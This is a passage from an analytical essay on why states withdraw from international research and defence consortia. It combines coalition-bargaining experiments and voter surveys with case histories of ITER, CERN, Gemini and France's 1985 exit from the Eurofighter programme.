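With experience, players moved away from equal splits when one of them was clearly stronger. In Leng's game with a core of 90, 40 and 20, player A averaged 77 points in three-way agreements over all 30 rounds and 85 over the last 15. *Equal division among the few* (Funaki, Sol and Willinger, 2025) reports the opposite effect in a game with three identical players and an empty core. More than 86 percent of the groups that formed were pairs, which left out the third player, and even splits within pairs became much more common over time.

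Murnighan and Roth (1977), in *The Effects of Communication and Information Availability in an Experimental Study*, tested a much more unequal game, in which a monopolist was indispensable to any deal and needed only one of two weaker players. The core gives the monopolist everything, because the weaker players can keep undercutting each other. The experiment used six sets of rules about what the players knew and whether they could talk, and the monopolist's earnings depended heavily on these rules. Across all six, the results came close to the Shapley value, which pays each player its average contribution over every order in which the players could join. The monopolist's Shapley value is two-thirds of the gain.

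The core predicted outcomes better in a market experiment. *An experiment on a core controversy* (Yan, Friedman and Munro, 2016) tested a well-known example in which the core predicts that adding one seller shifts the entire gain to the buyers. Critics had thought this implausible because the sellers could agree to hold out for a better price. In the experiment, the sellers seldom managed this, and did so less often over time. The side with fewer traders usually took a disproportionate share. Together with the monopolist's results, this suggests that a state with the only suitable site or engine can expect a large part of a consortium's gain, though probably not all of it.

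### Who can talk to whom

Shinoda and Funaki gave half of their students a chat window whose messages all three members of a trio could read. Most students got new partners every round, but some kept the same ones. The paper's regression coefficients imply these chances that all three would join:

| Setting | Core empty | Core not empty |
|---|---|---|
| New partners each round, no chat | 7% | 35% |
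| New partners each round, chat | 15% | 52% |
| Same partners, no chat | 9% | 40% |
| Same partners, chat | 32% | 74% |

When students could talk and kept the same partners, all three joined almost as often with an empty core as silent strangers did when a core existed. Consortium members also know each other and talk constantly, so experiments with silent strangers may understate how well a consortium would hold together. The result in the bottom row is tentative, however, because only one session of 30 students combined chat with fixed partners. Those students also sent few messages, so it isn't clear what effect the chat had. Members of a real consortium can also negotiate in private, which this experiment did not allow.

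The procedure can matter even more than chat. Shinoda and Funaki took their ten games from an earlier experiment by Nash and colleagues, in which the players elected one of themselves to divide the points. Nearly all of those trios stayed together, and more than half split the points equally. The possible gains were the same in both experiments, so a characteristic function alone would not have predicted the difference. The earlier experiment also kept the same partners and roles throughout, which gave players a reason not to be greedy.

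Players may also care who their partners are. *Group Identity and Coalition Formation* reports that when experimenters made players feel they belonged to a majority or a minority, majority players gave the minority player a smaller share than they gave each other. Consortium members could marginalize a state in the same way, even if its contribution were as valuable as theirs.

### How voters respond to withdrawal

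A minister may gain or lose votes by leaving a consortium, whatever the project is worth to the country. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *Public support for withdrawal from international organizations*, ran four survey experiments in the United States to see how voters react to withdrawal. Before one part of the study, they told respondents that international organisations sometimes fall short and asked whether the country should stay in such organisations. About 65 percent leaned towards staying and 35 percent towards leaving.

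In two of the experiments, run just before the 2020 election, about 1,800 attentive respondents chose between pairs of imaginary candidates for president in 2028. The researchers randomly varied each candidate's sex, race and years in politics, and whether the candidate would leave an imperfect organisation. One experiment also varied the candidate's party, and the other varied home region and domestic policies. Varying these features randomly let the researchers estimate how much each one changed the chance that a respondent would pick a candidate.

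Republicans were 5 percentage points more likely to choose a candidate who favoured withdrawal, while Democrats were 6 to 10 points less likely and independents 4 to 5 points less likely. The overall effect was negative in one version and indistinguishable from zero in the version that showed the candidate's party. These effects are moderate. For comparison, favouring some government role in the economy over none raised a candidate's support by about 8 points.

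The other two experiments tested whether a politician can make withdrawal more popular by justifying it. In the first, just after the 2018 midterm elections, respondents read that the United States had tried and failed to improve its position in an economic organisation. Some also read a sentence saying that the organisation had reduced national security, increased the negative effects of globalisation or cost too much for what the country got from it. The main results cover 479 people who passed an attention check. Support for leaving was 12 percent without a reason and 25 percent with one, and the three reasons had similar effects. Party made a larger difference, with 42 percent of Republicans and 4 percent of Democrats wanting to leave.

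In the last experiment, a hypothetical candidate boasted of creating jobs, cutting the deficit and pulling out of NATO, the World Trade Organization and the World Meteorological Organization. Some respondents also read that these bodies did not advance American interests. The extra sentence raised approval of the withdrawals and willingness to vote for the candidate by about 6 percent each. Independents accounted for most of the change.

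A third set of respondents instead read that the organisations' headquarters needed to move. This mundane reason affected voting about four-fifths as much as the appeal to national interests did, and the two differed clearly on only one of the four questions. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the location of a headquarters may be more political than they had assumed. Alternatively, voters may want to hear a reason but not care which one.

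How much a leader gains at home by leaving therefore depends on whose votes the leader needs. A Republican trying to win a primary could benefit from announcing a withdrawal. In a general election, the same announcement would risk losing independents, although a good justification might win some of them back. Leaving would mostly hurt a Democrat. An election that changes the governing party can change how much support a leader would lose by leaving.

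By von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's count, Democratic administrations in the United States have carried out seven withdrawals since the Second World War and Republican ones six, a smaller difference than their voters' views might suggest. Some of these withdrawals predate the surveys that show today's partisan divide, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that public opinion gives some leaders an opportunity to leave but does not determine whether they do. This is compatible with the observational studies, in which nationalism is not a consistent cause of withdrawal.

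The results may not apply to research consortia. Respondents read about NATO and the World Trade Organization, but few voters have heard of any particular fusion or accelerator project. A politician's justification might count for more with an unfamiliar project because voters have nothing to compare it with. Or the government might lose no votes because the withdrawal never reaches the news, in which case the people who matter are the scientists and firms that would lose access or contracts. The experiments also presented one side's argument without a reply from the opposition, so they probably overstate how much a justification would sway voters in a real campaign.

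### Replacing the negotiator

A more basic limit of the laboratory studies is that nobody can leave a group once it has agreed. The players also bargain for themselves, over small sums (about $13 on average in Tokyo, including the participation fee), and have no successors who might want something else. These experiments can show whether a division of payoffs attracts members at the start, but not whether it would survive a change of government.

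A better experiment would have trios share the cost of a facility for ten rounds and let any member leave between rounds at a known exit cost. Take the three states that value a facility at 60, 50 and 40, with B paying 33.3. After the fifth round, the experimenter would replace the person playing B in half of the trios. Independently, the experimenter would cut B's reward for membership from 50 to 25 in half of the trios, so that some trios would undergo only one of the two changes.

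If only payoffs matter, the lower reward should cause as many exits when B is replaced as when B stays. If a new decision-maker matters independently, replacing B should lead to more exits even when the reward is unchanged. The experimenter could also give some replacements different instructions, such as a bonus for money saved in the current round and nothing for benefits in later ones. That would imitate a minister who pays for a project now but will leave office before the results arrive.

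Another variation would let A and C change the cost shares in some trios but not others. A core division still exists when B's reward is 25, so trios that can renegotiate should keep B more often. If A and C cannot see B's reward, the experiment would also show how often they mistake a real problem for a bluff.

Such a study would need about 100 trios per condition to reliably detect a rise in exits from 10 to 25 percent. The four basic conditions would take about 1,200 people, roughly twice as many as Leng recruited. A matching survey could describe an unfamiliar research consortium and vary its yearly cost, the contracts held by local firms and whether the partners had offered better terms. If voters stopped supporting withdrawal once they heard about a better offer, renegotiation would help a government at home as well as in the consortium.

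## Case histories: research facilities with no close substitute

Large research facilities roughly reproduce the conditions of a laboratory experiment that holds each player's outside option fixed while something else varies. No member could easily build a comparable machine alone, and that seldom changes. The Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main accelerator, cost $4.75 billion to build and costs about $1 billion a year to run. In *America and the International Future of Science*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences considers it unlikely that even the United States would have paid for it alone. The country had already abandoned its own Superconducting Super Collider after spending $2 billion and seeing the estimated cost grow from $4.4 billion to $11 billion.

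A member that leaves one of these facilities has no similar one to join, but its government can spend the contribution on other research. It is often hard to tell whether ministers wanted to fund that research or only used it as an excuse to leave.

### The United States leaves ITER

The United States left ITER, the international fusion reactor, in the late 1990s over construction costs it had not yet agreed to pay. It later rejoined and stayed while its expected share of the cost rose severalfold.

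ITER is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets confine a gas hot enough for hydrogen nuclei to fuse. The project grew out of a 1985 summit in Geneva. From 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia designed the reactor under a six-year agreement that ran out on 21 July 1998. By then they expected construction to cost about $10 billion and operation another $500 million a year.

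The United States had no similar machine to use instead. *The ITER Decision and U.S. Fusion R&D*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology that argued for joining, estimated that a tokamak that advanced the field would have cost at least $1 billion and noted that Congress had twice in a decade refused to build one. Princeton's large tokamak closed in 1997. Other ways of confining the gas were cheaper but, by the article's estimate, at least 20 years behind.

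Domestic politics in the United States changed before the decision on ITER. Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994, and the next year Congress gave the fusion programme 40 percent less than the Energy Department had requested. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg 2000) attributes that cut largely to a wish to rein in federal spending. It also finds that worries about energy supply, which had helped fusion in the 1970s, had faded by the early 1980s. The fusion budget fell from $365 million in fiscal 1995 to $225 million in fiscal 1997. The United States cut its yearly contribution to the design work from a promised $85 million to $55 million, and its officials suggested paying the same amount towards construction, which would have covered about 5 percent of the cost.

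In its report on the fiscal 1999 budget, the House Appropriations Committee refused to fund ITER or a cheaper version it called "ITER-Lite". It questioned whether the tokamak was the most promising technology and whether the partners were willing and able to meet their commitments. It also complained that after ten years and $345 million of American money, the partners had not chosen a site. The United States was partly responsible for this delay. It had said it would not offer a site, and according to the article in Issues in Science and Technology, the small contribution it offered was a major reason the governments could not agree to start building.

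Lack of money does not fully explain the refusal. The committee had to cut net domestic spending by more than $400 million that year, yet it recommended $232 million for fusion, slightly more than the administration had requested. It also raised the American contribution to the Large Hadron Collider from $35 million to $65 million. Six years after using the word "model" for ITER, the committee hoped that the collider would become a model for "sensible cost-sharing international partnerships".

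In the same tight budget year, one committee considered funding for two shared machines that the United States could not easily replace, and only ITER lost its funding. The collider had a site and a host committed to building it. ITER had neither, and the committee also doubted its technology. This comparison supports the payoff explanation, though the payoff here is the committee's own estimate, and many fusion scientists thought ITER was worth much more.

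### What the partners offered in 1998

On 25 June 1998 the ITER Council, the project's governing body, told its director to keep working on a design with about half the direct capital cost. *ITER Update* (1998), in the bulletin Fusion Program Notes, reported that Europe and Russia were ready to extend the agreement and that Japan was waiting to see what the United States did. The House committee had already dismissed the idea of a cheaper reactor because it would address only one of the committee's concerns.

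James Sensenbrenner, who chaired the House Science Committee, also urged the Energy Department not to sign. Steve Dean, the president of Fusion Power Associates, tried to reassure him that the extension did not commit anyone to building ITER or the United States to spending a particular sum. Sensenbrenner seems to have disliked the extension partly for that reason. In his reply, printed in Fusion Program Notes' *Sensenbrenner Visits Japan* (1998), he called for "well-defined and enforceable terms from the outset".

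Europe, Japan and Russia signed a three-year extension of the ITER agreement. According to Fusion Program Notes' *ITER Extension Agreement* (1998), the Energy Department had been ready to sign for months but gave way to Congress. In Putnam's terms, this was an involuntary defection. In September a new energy secretary, Bill Richardson, signed for only one year. A week later Congress provided $12.2 million to finish and close out the American work. In the accompanying report, lawmakers told the department not to sign a further extension without the written consent of the responsible committees in both houses, according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *DOE FY99 Appropriations* (1998).

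Staying would have cost little at first. Nuclear Engineering International put the American commitment in the first year of the extension at $12 million. Closing out cost $19.3 million, according to GAO's *Fusion Research* (1999), a review by Congress's auditors. Part of that money paid for finishing research that the United States wanted anyway, and staying would have brought more pressure to help pay for construction. Congress was therefore probably rejecting the later cost of construction more than the first year's cost.

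Several sources date the United States' departure to 1998, when Congress made its decision, while Physics Today's *US falters on commitments to international science projects* (2008) gives 1999. The later date is closer to the completed exit, since Richardson's extension ran until July 1999.

An analyst could also reasonably call this decision a refusal to renew rather than a withdrawal. In its report on the fiscal 1996 budget, Congress had described the United States as committed to the design phase through fiscal 1998, and the country completed that phase. Either way, American scientists went home and the project's San Diego office closed, with the loss of about 60 jobs.

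### The cheaper reactor and the return

The other three partners continued without the United States, which is what the delta-core assumes remaining members will do. A senior source in the European programme told Times Higher Education that continuing would be relatively straightforward because the American contribution had been shrinking. The partners settled on a smaller reactor estimated to cost $5 billion.

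The saving was probably smaller than the drop from $10 billion to $5 billion. The earlier figure included an allowance for uncertainty on top of about $8.7 billion in listed costs. The National Research Council (2002) noted that the later figure included no contingency and left out the development of some instruments. On a like-for-like basis, the cost had fallen by closer to two-fifths than a half.

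The National Academies' *A Review of the DOE Plan for U.S. Participation in ITER* reports that American fusion scientists judged the new design favourably and noted that it included changes the United States had advocated. In December 2002 the National Research Council advised the government to rejoin the negotiations, and President George W. Bush announced on 30 January 2003 that it would. Physics Today's *US Plans to Rejoin ITER Collaboration* (2003) reports that his administration considered the lower cost reasonable. The administration expected to pay about 10 percent of the cost, or $500 million over eight years.

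That was close to the dollar amount American officials had suggested before the exit. The earlier offer of $55 million a year would have covered about 5 percent of a $10 billion reactor, and supporters of ITER doubted that construction could go ahead on that basis. After the redesign, a similar sum covered twice the share, which was enough for an ordinary membership. A federal advisory committee, however, estimated that full membership would cost $100 million a year.

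Politics had also changed. The Bush administration tied ITER to its programme for hydrogen-powered cars, because a fusion plant could produce hydrogen as a by-product. Raymond Orbach, head of the Energy Department's science office, had pushed hard to rejoin and stressed global warming, which worried the president much less. The lower price and the new administration both favoured rejoining, so the timing alone cannot separate their effects.

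The United States returned after the others had made the project cheaper, but its return was probably not the result of a successful bargain. The ITER Council had ordered the half-price design before the agreement lapsed, and the partners had their own reasons for wanting a cheaper machine. They would probably have redesigned ITER even if the United States had stayed, with American engineers taking part. Pressure from Congress may have hurried them. The reactor was still a tokamak, so the redesign did not meet the committee's objection to the technology.

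### A missed payment and a rising bill

The partners signed the ITER agreement in 2006, and it came into force in October 2007. Two months later, Congress provided no money for the American contribution in fiscal 2008, although the Energy Department had requested $160 million for the project. Congress left only about $10.7 million, for related research.

Congress cut the reactor's funding for reasons unrelated to the project. Spending committees in both houses had approved the full amount, Physics Today reported. In December, congressional leaders had to shrink their bills to meet Bush's spending limits, and they retaliated by cutting one of his own priorities, increases for basic research.

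The cut in American funding for ITER is one of the clearest cases of a domestic shock in the record, and it led to arrears rather than an exit. The United States still owed the missed contribution under the agreement, and the administration requested $214.5 million for the next year. ITER's director said the cut would delay the experiment only slightly. His predecessor, Robert Aymar, thought the damage to American credibility would be harder to repair and might end the country's chance of hosting a future collider.

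Some American officials blamed the yearly budget process. Albrecht Wagner, who directed Germany's DESY accelerator laboratory, replied that Germany also budgets every year or two, but its parliamentary committees consult the affected agencies before cutting funds. If he is right, how often a legislature votes on the budget matters less than whether it consults people who understand the commitment.

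Over the next few years the payoff from membership worsened. The GAO found that the estimated cost to the United States rose from $1.1 billion in 2005 to $3.9 billion in 2013. A Senate spending panel later ordered a withdrawal, while the House wanted to keep paying. The United States remained a member. The Physics Today report *Senate panel orders US withdrawal from ITER* quotes a Senate staffer's warning that leaving would require negotiations with the six other parties and might bring penalties.

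In 2018 an expert committee again advised the United States to stay in ITER, according to the National Academies' *To Benefit From its Investments in Fusion Energy, U.S. Should Remain in ITER* (2018). By 2024 the date for full operation had slipped to 2039, and the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025) counted at least 25 private fusion companies in the United States alone. Congress still provided $240 million for fiscal 2024, despite the delay, higher costs and these possible substitutes.

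Part of the explanation is probably that the two agreements had different default outcomes when American politicians disagreed. In 1998 the agreement lapsed unless the United States signed again, and both houses of Congress opposed signing. Under the later agreement, which set up a 35-year membership, the country stayed in unless it acted to leave, and the two houses could not agree to leave. The two-level model predicts this difference.

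France had also become the host, and Congress had required that the American share of ITER's high-technology manufacturing at least match the country's financial contribution. Leaving in the 2010s would therefore have hurt American suppliers in a way that leaving in 1998 did not.

### Britain's threat to leave CERN

In the mid-1980s a shortage of money for academic science led Britain to consider leaving CERN. Kenneth Baker, the education and science secretary, had an additional £24 million to allocate among competing claims. According to Stevenson's *Funding Crisis Forces Britain Closer to Pulling Out of CERN*, Baker's advisers did not recommend immediate withdrawal. But in a private letter they reportedly told him that they "would have no option" but to recommend withdrawal in the future unless Britain's contribution fell substantially.

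The pressure to withdraw from CERN came from the state of British science funding. No rival laboratory was involved, and CERN's scientific value had not fallen. Two of its researchers had won the Nobel Prize in 1984. According to Stevenson, withdrawal would have gone together with an end to British support for particle physics, so the alternative to membership was to give up the field and spend the money on other science.

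The advisers named a price for continued membership, which suggests that Britain still valued CERN, but at less than it was paying. This corresponds to the middle range in the facility example, where a member would leave on the old terms but stay for a lower share. A review followed, and Britain remained a member.

The case fits both the domestic and the bargaining explanations, because a budget shock created the problem and the proposed remedy was a cheaper membership. The demand also came before the outcome, as a test of the bargaining explanation requires. But the advisers were writing to their own minister, so their letter was a warning inside the British government before it was a threat to CERN. Baker might have rejected their advice even without a concession, so Britain's continued membership does not by itself show that a concession kept it in. Evidence that Britain's payments fell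 after the review would strengthen the bargaining explanation.

### Austria's proposal of 2009

According to Physics Today, Hahn's plan to take Austria out of CERN would have saved about €16 million a year, or roughly 2 percent of CERN's budget. Agence France-Presse's *Austria to pull out of European CERN institute* (2009) puts the figure at €20 million. The agency also reports that CERN took 70 percent of all the money available for joining international institutes, not only those in the natural sciences.

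On the lower figure, the whole budget was about €23 million, which left €7 million for everything except CERN. A 10 percent cut would have saved €2.3 million. To save that much while sparing CERN, Hahn would have had to cut funding for all the other projects by a third. This helps to explain why moderate budget pressure threatened a membership that many Austrian physicists considered essential.

Hahn wanted to fund smaller projects instead, including a giant telescope, an X-ray laser in Hamburg and an archive of biological samples. He called Austria's role at CERN rather limited and described the withdrawal as a "pause". He noted that about 30 states already worked with CERN without being members, and his ministry hoped to keep sending doctoral students there.

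Hahn may therefore have hoped to free-ride on the remaining members. Christian Fabjan, who directed Austria's Institute of High Energy Physics, thought this would not work. He expected Austrian particle physics to fade within five to ten years without a strong connection to CERN.

Hahn does not seem to have been bargaining. Fabjan believed there was room to negotiate, but the ministry's spokesman said talks with CERN would only be about limiting the damage from leaving. Neither news report mentions a request for a lower contribution or an offer from CERN.

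Within a week, more than 20,000 people had signed a petition against the plan, about a hundred times one estimate of the number of particle physicists in Austria. The chancellor may have blocked the plan because of the protests or because he objected to a coalition partner making such a decision. Either way, Austria stayed with no reported change in its membership terms, so both the proposal and its defeat came from domestic politics.

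The news agency's headline presented the withdrawal as settled, so a dataset built from news archives could easily count it as an exit.

### Britain's research cuts of 2007

In December 2007 Britain's Science and Technology Facilities Council, which paid for the country's share of large physics projects, ran short of money and announced cuts to several of them. According to a news report quoted in Carroll's *UK Physics Investment Decimated*, the council planned to stop work on the International Linear Collider, a proposed successor to the Large Hadron Collider, and to leave the Gemini partnership, in which seven nations ran twin telescopes in Hawaii and Chile. It also planned to end support for high-energy gamma-ray astronomy and for ground-based instruments that study the Sun's effects on the Earth.

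The council said it did not see "a practicable path" to building the collider on a reasonable timescale. CERN Courier's *Why particle physics needs stability* (2008) instead blamed a reorganisation of British funding and a preference for national facilities, which are easier to defend politically because they are in an MP's constituency. The two explanations are compatible, because a council that has to cut something will look first at a machine that may never be built.

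That same month, the budget dispute in Washington reduced American support for the collider from an expected $60 million to $15 million. Japan's main accelerator laboratory continued to endorse the work. The project's prospects were therefore not bad enough to drive every participant away, and the cuts came in the two countries with a funding crisis at home. But the participants may also have valued the project differently, since some hoped to host the collider, which would make continued research worth more to them.

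Britain had signed no treaty that obliged it to keep funding the collider, so it could stop paying. British teams had led the work on several parts of the machine, and their departure left work for others to take over. CERN Courier contrasts such loose arrangements with CERN's own treaty, which gives CERN more stable funding. Britain did not leave CERN in 2007, although the shortfall affected the same branch of science.

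The Gemini decision took longer to settle. The government found the money, and Physics Today reported in October 2008 that Britain had stayed in. The telescopes were already producing observations, while the collider was still a design, which may be why Britain stayed only in Gemini. It then left at the end of 2012, when the partnership agreement ran out. Whether the case is recorded as a reversed announcement or a completed exit therefore depends on whether the analysis stops in 2008 or continues through 2012.

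### American proposals and announcements, 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the Trump administration sent Congress a budget for fiscal 2026 that would cut National Science Foundation support for the Large Hadron Collider from $20.5 million to $12 million. Support for LIGO, an American gravitational-wave observatory that works with European partners, would fall from $48 million to $29 million, enough to keep only one of its two sites fully running.

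These were proposals, and Congress decides how much to appropriate. Even if Congress had accepted the CERN figure, the United States would only have reduced its participation, because it is an observer at CERN and has no membership to give up. Full membership would require Congress to promise money beyond its yearly budget, which Science|Business, a news service on research policy, calls politically impossible.

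The foundation explained the cuts only as choices in a "constrained fiscal environment". The same budget raised defence spending, and Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist, argued that the science cuts were paying for a new missile-defence system. Foster opposed the budget, so his account of its motives needs independent support. But the proposed cuts also affected research ships and American telescopes, which suggests that the cause was a change of priorities in Washington and not a problem at CERN.

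In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies. Science|Business' *US withdraws from multiple global research and technology organisations* (2026) describes those most relevant to science, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the International Renewable Energy Agency, the United Nations University and a group of European laboratories that study roads. None of the bodies it describes runs an accelerator, a reactor or a telescope.

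The order only announced the withdrawal, and the article notes doubts about whether the president can leave such bodies without Congress. In 1998, Congress forced a reluctant Energy Department to leave ITER.

When one government leaves dozens of bodies at once, the cause is probably domestic, since the bodies are unlikely to have all become worse value at the same time. The choice of bodies still needs explaining. Many worked on climate or renewable energy, which fits the administration's wider policy, but the news service found the reasons for leaving some others, including the roads group, unclear. Some of these memberships may also have brought the United States little benefit, so leaving them is weak evidence of how it would treat a facility that its scientists could not replace.

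### Coding the cases

| Case | Type of event | Closest explanation | Why the coding is disputable |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and ITER, 1998–99 | Completed exit, followed by a return | Domestic politics and a poor expected payoff | The agreement had expired, and the committee objected to the project itself |
| United States and ITER, 2008 | Missed contribution | Domestic shock | Little dispute about the cause, but it was not an exit |
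| United States and ITER, after 2008 | Proposed withdrawal, member stayed | Worsening payoff, offset by exit costs and a divided Congress | The benefits to American suppliers may also have kept it in |
| Britain and CERN, mid-1980s | Conditional threat, member stayed | Domestic shock that led to bargaining | The advisers were writing to their own minister, and a concession may not have decided the outcome |
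| Austria and CERN, 2009 | Reversed proposal | Domestic politics | The minister named other uses for the money |
| Britain and the International Linear Collider, 2007 | Completed withdrawal from design work | Domestic shock | The funding council also doubted the project's prospects |
| Britain and Gemini, 2007–12 | Reversed announcement, then a completed exit | Domestic shock | The two decisions were years apart and may have had different causes |
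| United States, shared physics projects, 2025 | Budget proposal | Domestic politics | Reduced participation at most |
| United States and 66 bodies, 2026 | Announcement | Domestic politics | Most of the bodies are unlike a technology consortium |

The domestic explanation appears in nearly every row, but the choice of cases favours it. Because these facilities have no close substitute, members could not leave for a better alternative, which is one of the main reasons for leaving under the payoff explanation. Many of the accounts also come from physics magazines and from people who wanted the projects to continue, who are more likely to blame politicians than to conclude that a facility was poor value. Finance ministries would probably explain some of these cases differently.

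The table also shows that similar pressures had different results. Congress paid for one shared machine and refused another in 1998. Britain's funding council was slower to give up working telescopes than a planned collider. Whether a commitment survives a shock seems to depend partly on what the project offers and how easily a government can stop paying for it.

These case histories overrepresent well-known exits and near-exits because those leave behind letters, petitions and news reports. A government that suffers the same shock but keeps paying leaves little record beyond its accounts. Nineteen other states belonged to CERN during the 2009 recession. If only Austria proposed leaving that year, the recession was a weak cause of exit from CERN, even though Austria's case alone suggests otherwise.

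## Case histories: aircraft and rockets a member could build alone

A country with a strong aircraft industry can leave a joint fighter programme and still get a fighter, whereas a country that leaves CERN can't build another Large Hadron Collider. The payoff explanation ought to fit these cases best, because at least one member has a credible outside option. France is the fullest example. In August 1985 it split with Britain, West Germany, Italy and Spain over the aircraft that became the Eurofighter Typhoon, and it built the Rafale instead.

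### The aircraft France wanted

All five air forces expected to need a new fighter in the mid-1990s, and their staffs began talks in 1983. A similar project had collapsed in 1981, partly because France and the others disagreed about who would lead it and whose engine it would use. Dassault, the French manufacturer, had carried on with its own design, which became the Rafale.

*Eurofighter Typhoon Part 1* (Ritchie, 2025), an official history for the Royal Air Force, follows the negotiations from the British side. Ritchie is openly scornful of French conduct, and much of his evidence on French motives is what British officials believed at the time. His account is therefore stronger on what each side asked for than on why they asked for it.

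| Issue | France | Britain | Agreement without France, August 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty weight | 8.5 tonnes at first, then 9.5 as a firm limit | About 10.5 tonnes at first | 9.75 tonnes |
| Thrust of each engine | 80–82 kilonewtons in 1984, 86–87 by July 1985 | At least 92 kilonewtons | 90 kilonewtons |
| Main task | More weight on ground attack, possibly from aircraft carriers | Air combat | Air combat, with some ground attack |
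| Leadership | A design office in Paris and a French technical director | Equal partners | Joint companies for airframe and engine |

A light aircraft suited France for several reasons. The Christian Science Monitor's *West Germany, Britain, and Italy to develop fighter plane for 1990s* reported that France already had the Mirage 2000 as a fighter and hoped to export several hundred of the lighter aircraft for ground support. French officials also wanted the aircraft to fly from the carrier Foch, whose catapult and deck limited how much it could weigh. A heavier aircraft would also have needed more thrust than the French engine maker SNECMA planned for its new M88.

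The aircraft's weight became the main public dispute because ministers used it as a rough measure of sophistication and cost. By the spring of 1985 the two sides were a quarter of a tonne apart, and the British defence secretary, Michael Heseltine, doubted that such a gap should decide anything. His air marshals replied that the gap would be closer to three-quarters of a tonne once the aircraft was in service.

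The other four countries' later conduct suggests that Heseltine had a point. In January 1986 their firms estimated that the aircraft would weigh 9.9 tonnes, or 10.5 with everything the air forces had asked for, and the governments eventually accepted a limit of 10. Before they agreed, West Germany's procurement chief warned that his government might find the programme unacceptable, and the four also quarrelled over the radar and the engine for the prototypes. All four stayed through these disputes, so a disagreement about weight did not have to break up the programme.

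### Work shares and a rival design

Leadership and work shares were harder to compromise on. In May 1985 a British cabinet committee asked for work shares of about 25 percent each for Britain, France and West Germany, and told Heseltine to make every effort to stop France leading the airframe work. According to The Christian Science Monitor, France wanted up to 46 percent, along with design leadership and the M88 engine. If France had got 46 percent and Britain and West Germany 25 each, Italy and Spain would have shared the remaining 4 percent. Ritchie reports that the French defence minister, Charles Hernu, had earlier seemed to accept 24.5 percent, so the higher figure may have been a bargaining position.

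Dassault behaved like a firm that did not need the project. It refused to take part in the joint technical studies, and in February 1985 officials received two designs, one from Dassault and one from the other four manufacturers. The French procurement chief declined to order the company to cooperate. Dassault told the West German defence minister, Manfred Wörner, that French rules prevented it from sharing technical information until the governments had committed to a project it would lead, but neither Wörner nor Heseltine believed this.

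In March 1985, four months before the break, the British ambassador in Paris wrote that France was under less time pressure than the others, because every delay let Dassault sell more Mirage 2000s, and that it was using the talks to turn Dassault's design into a viable programme. His government disliked the French position, but his assessment of France's outside option predates the exit, as an estimate of slack should. Ritchie, writing with hindsight, concludes that only France could realistically consider building its own fighter. Britain's Defence Sales Organisation, which promoted arms exports, suggested that an all-British fighter would be better than further compromise, but Ritchie thinks the cost would probably have ruled it out.

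Heseltine argued that a national programme would cost 15 to 20 percent more than a joint one. But by building alone, France could keep all the design work and a large export business, which he put at about 1,500 Mirages. Simon (1993), in *Prospects for the French Fighter Industry in a Post-Cold War Environment*, explains that France's small home market had forced Dassault to export aggressively. A joint fighter would have meant sharing those customers with British and German firms. She also notes that the Rafale would compete directly with American fighters in a shrinking market, so building alone may have been worth less than it seemed in 1985.

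### What the remaining members did

On 8 June 1985 the British, German, Italian and Spanish manufacturers wrote jointly to their defence ministers that the most profitable way forward was to build on what the four had already agreed. The ministers gave the five-nation project until 15 July. West Germany then tried one more compromise, which France rejected.

In Turin on 2 August, Britain, West Germany and Italy signed an agreement to go ahead. They divided the work 38, 38 and 24 percent and allowed France and Spain to join later. Spain signed in September.

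Under the core, a member asks for too much if the others could do better as a group without it. This is roughly what happened in Turin, where Britain and West Germany each got 38 percent of the work instead of the 25 percent on offer in a five-nation project, although Spain's arrival later reduced their shares. Warren (2022) likewise argues in a set of consultancy slides, *The Eurofighter Consortium's Development of the Typhoon Fighter Aircraft*, that France's withdrawal increased what the other partners stood to gain.

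But a larger share of the work benefits a member only up to a point, because the member has to pay for it. The Christian Science Monitor put the cost of the three-nation project at $14 billion. If payments followed work, a 38 percent share would cost $5.3 billion and a 25 percent share $3.5 billion. Manufacturers would welcome the extra $1.8 billion of work, but finance ministries might object to paying for it.

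France's exit also hurt the others by creating a competitor, which a departure from CERN would not do. Heseltine regretted that Europe's manufacturers would now spend 20 years selling similar aircraft to the same customers. In October President Mitterrand proposed that French firms contribute to the Eurofighter and other European firms to the Rafale. The four asked for specific proposals but never received any. France sought Spain as a partner on the Rafale in 1987 and again in 1988, but Spain refused both times and stayed in the smaller group.

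France took part in the studies and signed the air forces' joint requirement in 1984 but refused to join the next phase, so strictly speaking it did not withdraw. The United States' departure from ITER raises the same coding problem.

The bargaining explanation also has some support, because France made its demands before the break and the others made concessions. Britain accepted a lighter and less agile aircraft to keep France in. Sources disagree about whether the partners also conceded leadership. *Who's in the cockpit?* (DeVore and Weiss 2014) states in a note that they agreed to make Dassault the prime contractor, West Germany reluctantly. Ritchie's documents show that Britain resisted this to the end. If the note is right, France left after winning its most important demand, which would be hard to explain as bargaining. Ritchie is more convincing about the British position, since he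 quotes the cabinet committee's instructions, but another government may have been willing to concede.

### Who decided in Paris

DeVore and Weiss compare French and British decisions about joint combat aircraft and ask why two similar states chose differently. They draw their answer from research on varieties of capitalism, which studies how relations between governments and firms differ across economies. They argue that senior French officials and the heads of large arms firms belonged to the same close networks, so a firm could block a government decision it disliked. The British government was less close to its manufacturers and could impose joint projects on them, even when they had promising designs of their own.

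By one account, Émile Blanc, who ran the French procurement agency, asked Hernu on 2 August 1985 for permission to withdraw from the joint fighter. Hernu trusted his judgement and agreed. Blanc had been to the same two engineering schools as Serge Dassault, and in 1986 he became managing director of SNECMA. Consistent with this account, Ritchie reports that while the officials were meeting in Turin, the French prime minister told Margaret Thatcher that his country's "technicians" opposed the European fighter but that Mitterrand was strongly for it.

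This explanation is domestic but involves no domestic shock. France had the same president and defence minister in the summer of 1985 as a year earlier, and Hernu resigned only afterwards, over an unrelated scandal. French behaviour also changed little between governments. In 1967, under a conservative president, France left the Anglo-French Variable Geometry aircraft project, a decision DeVore and Weiss trace to a competing Dassault design, the Mirage G. In 1985, under a Socialist president, Dassault again had a competing design.

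DeVore and Weiss's argument is probably best understood as a payoff explanation in which the player is Dassault rather than the French state. Dassault compared its position inside and outside the project, and French institutions allowed its preference to become national policy. On this view, an election would change little unless the new government also changed who had influence over procurement.

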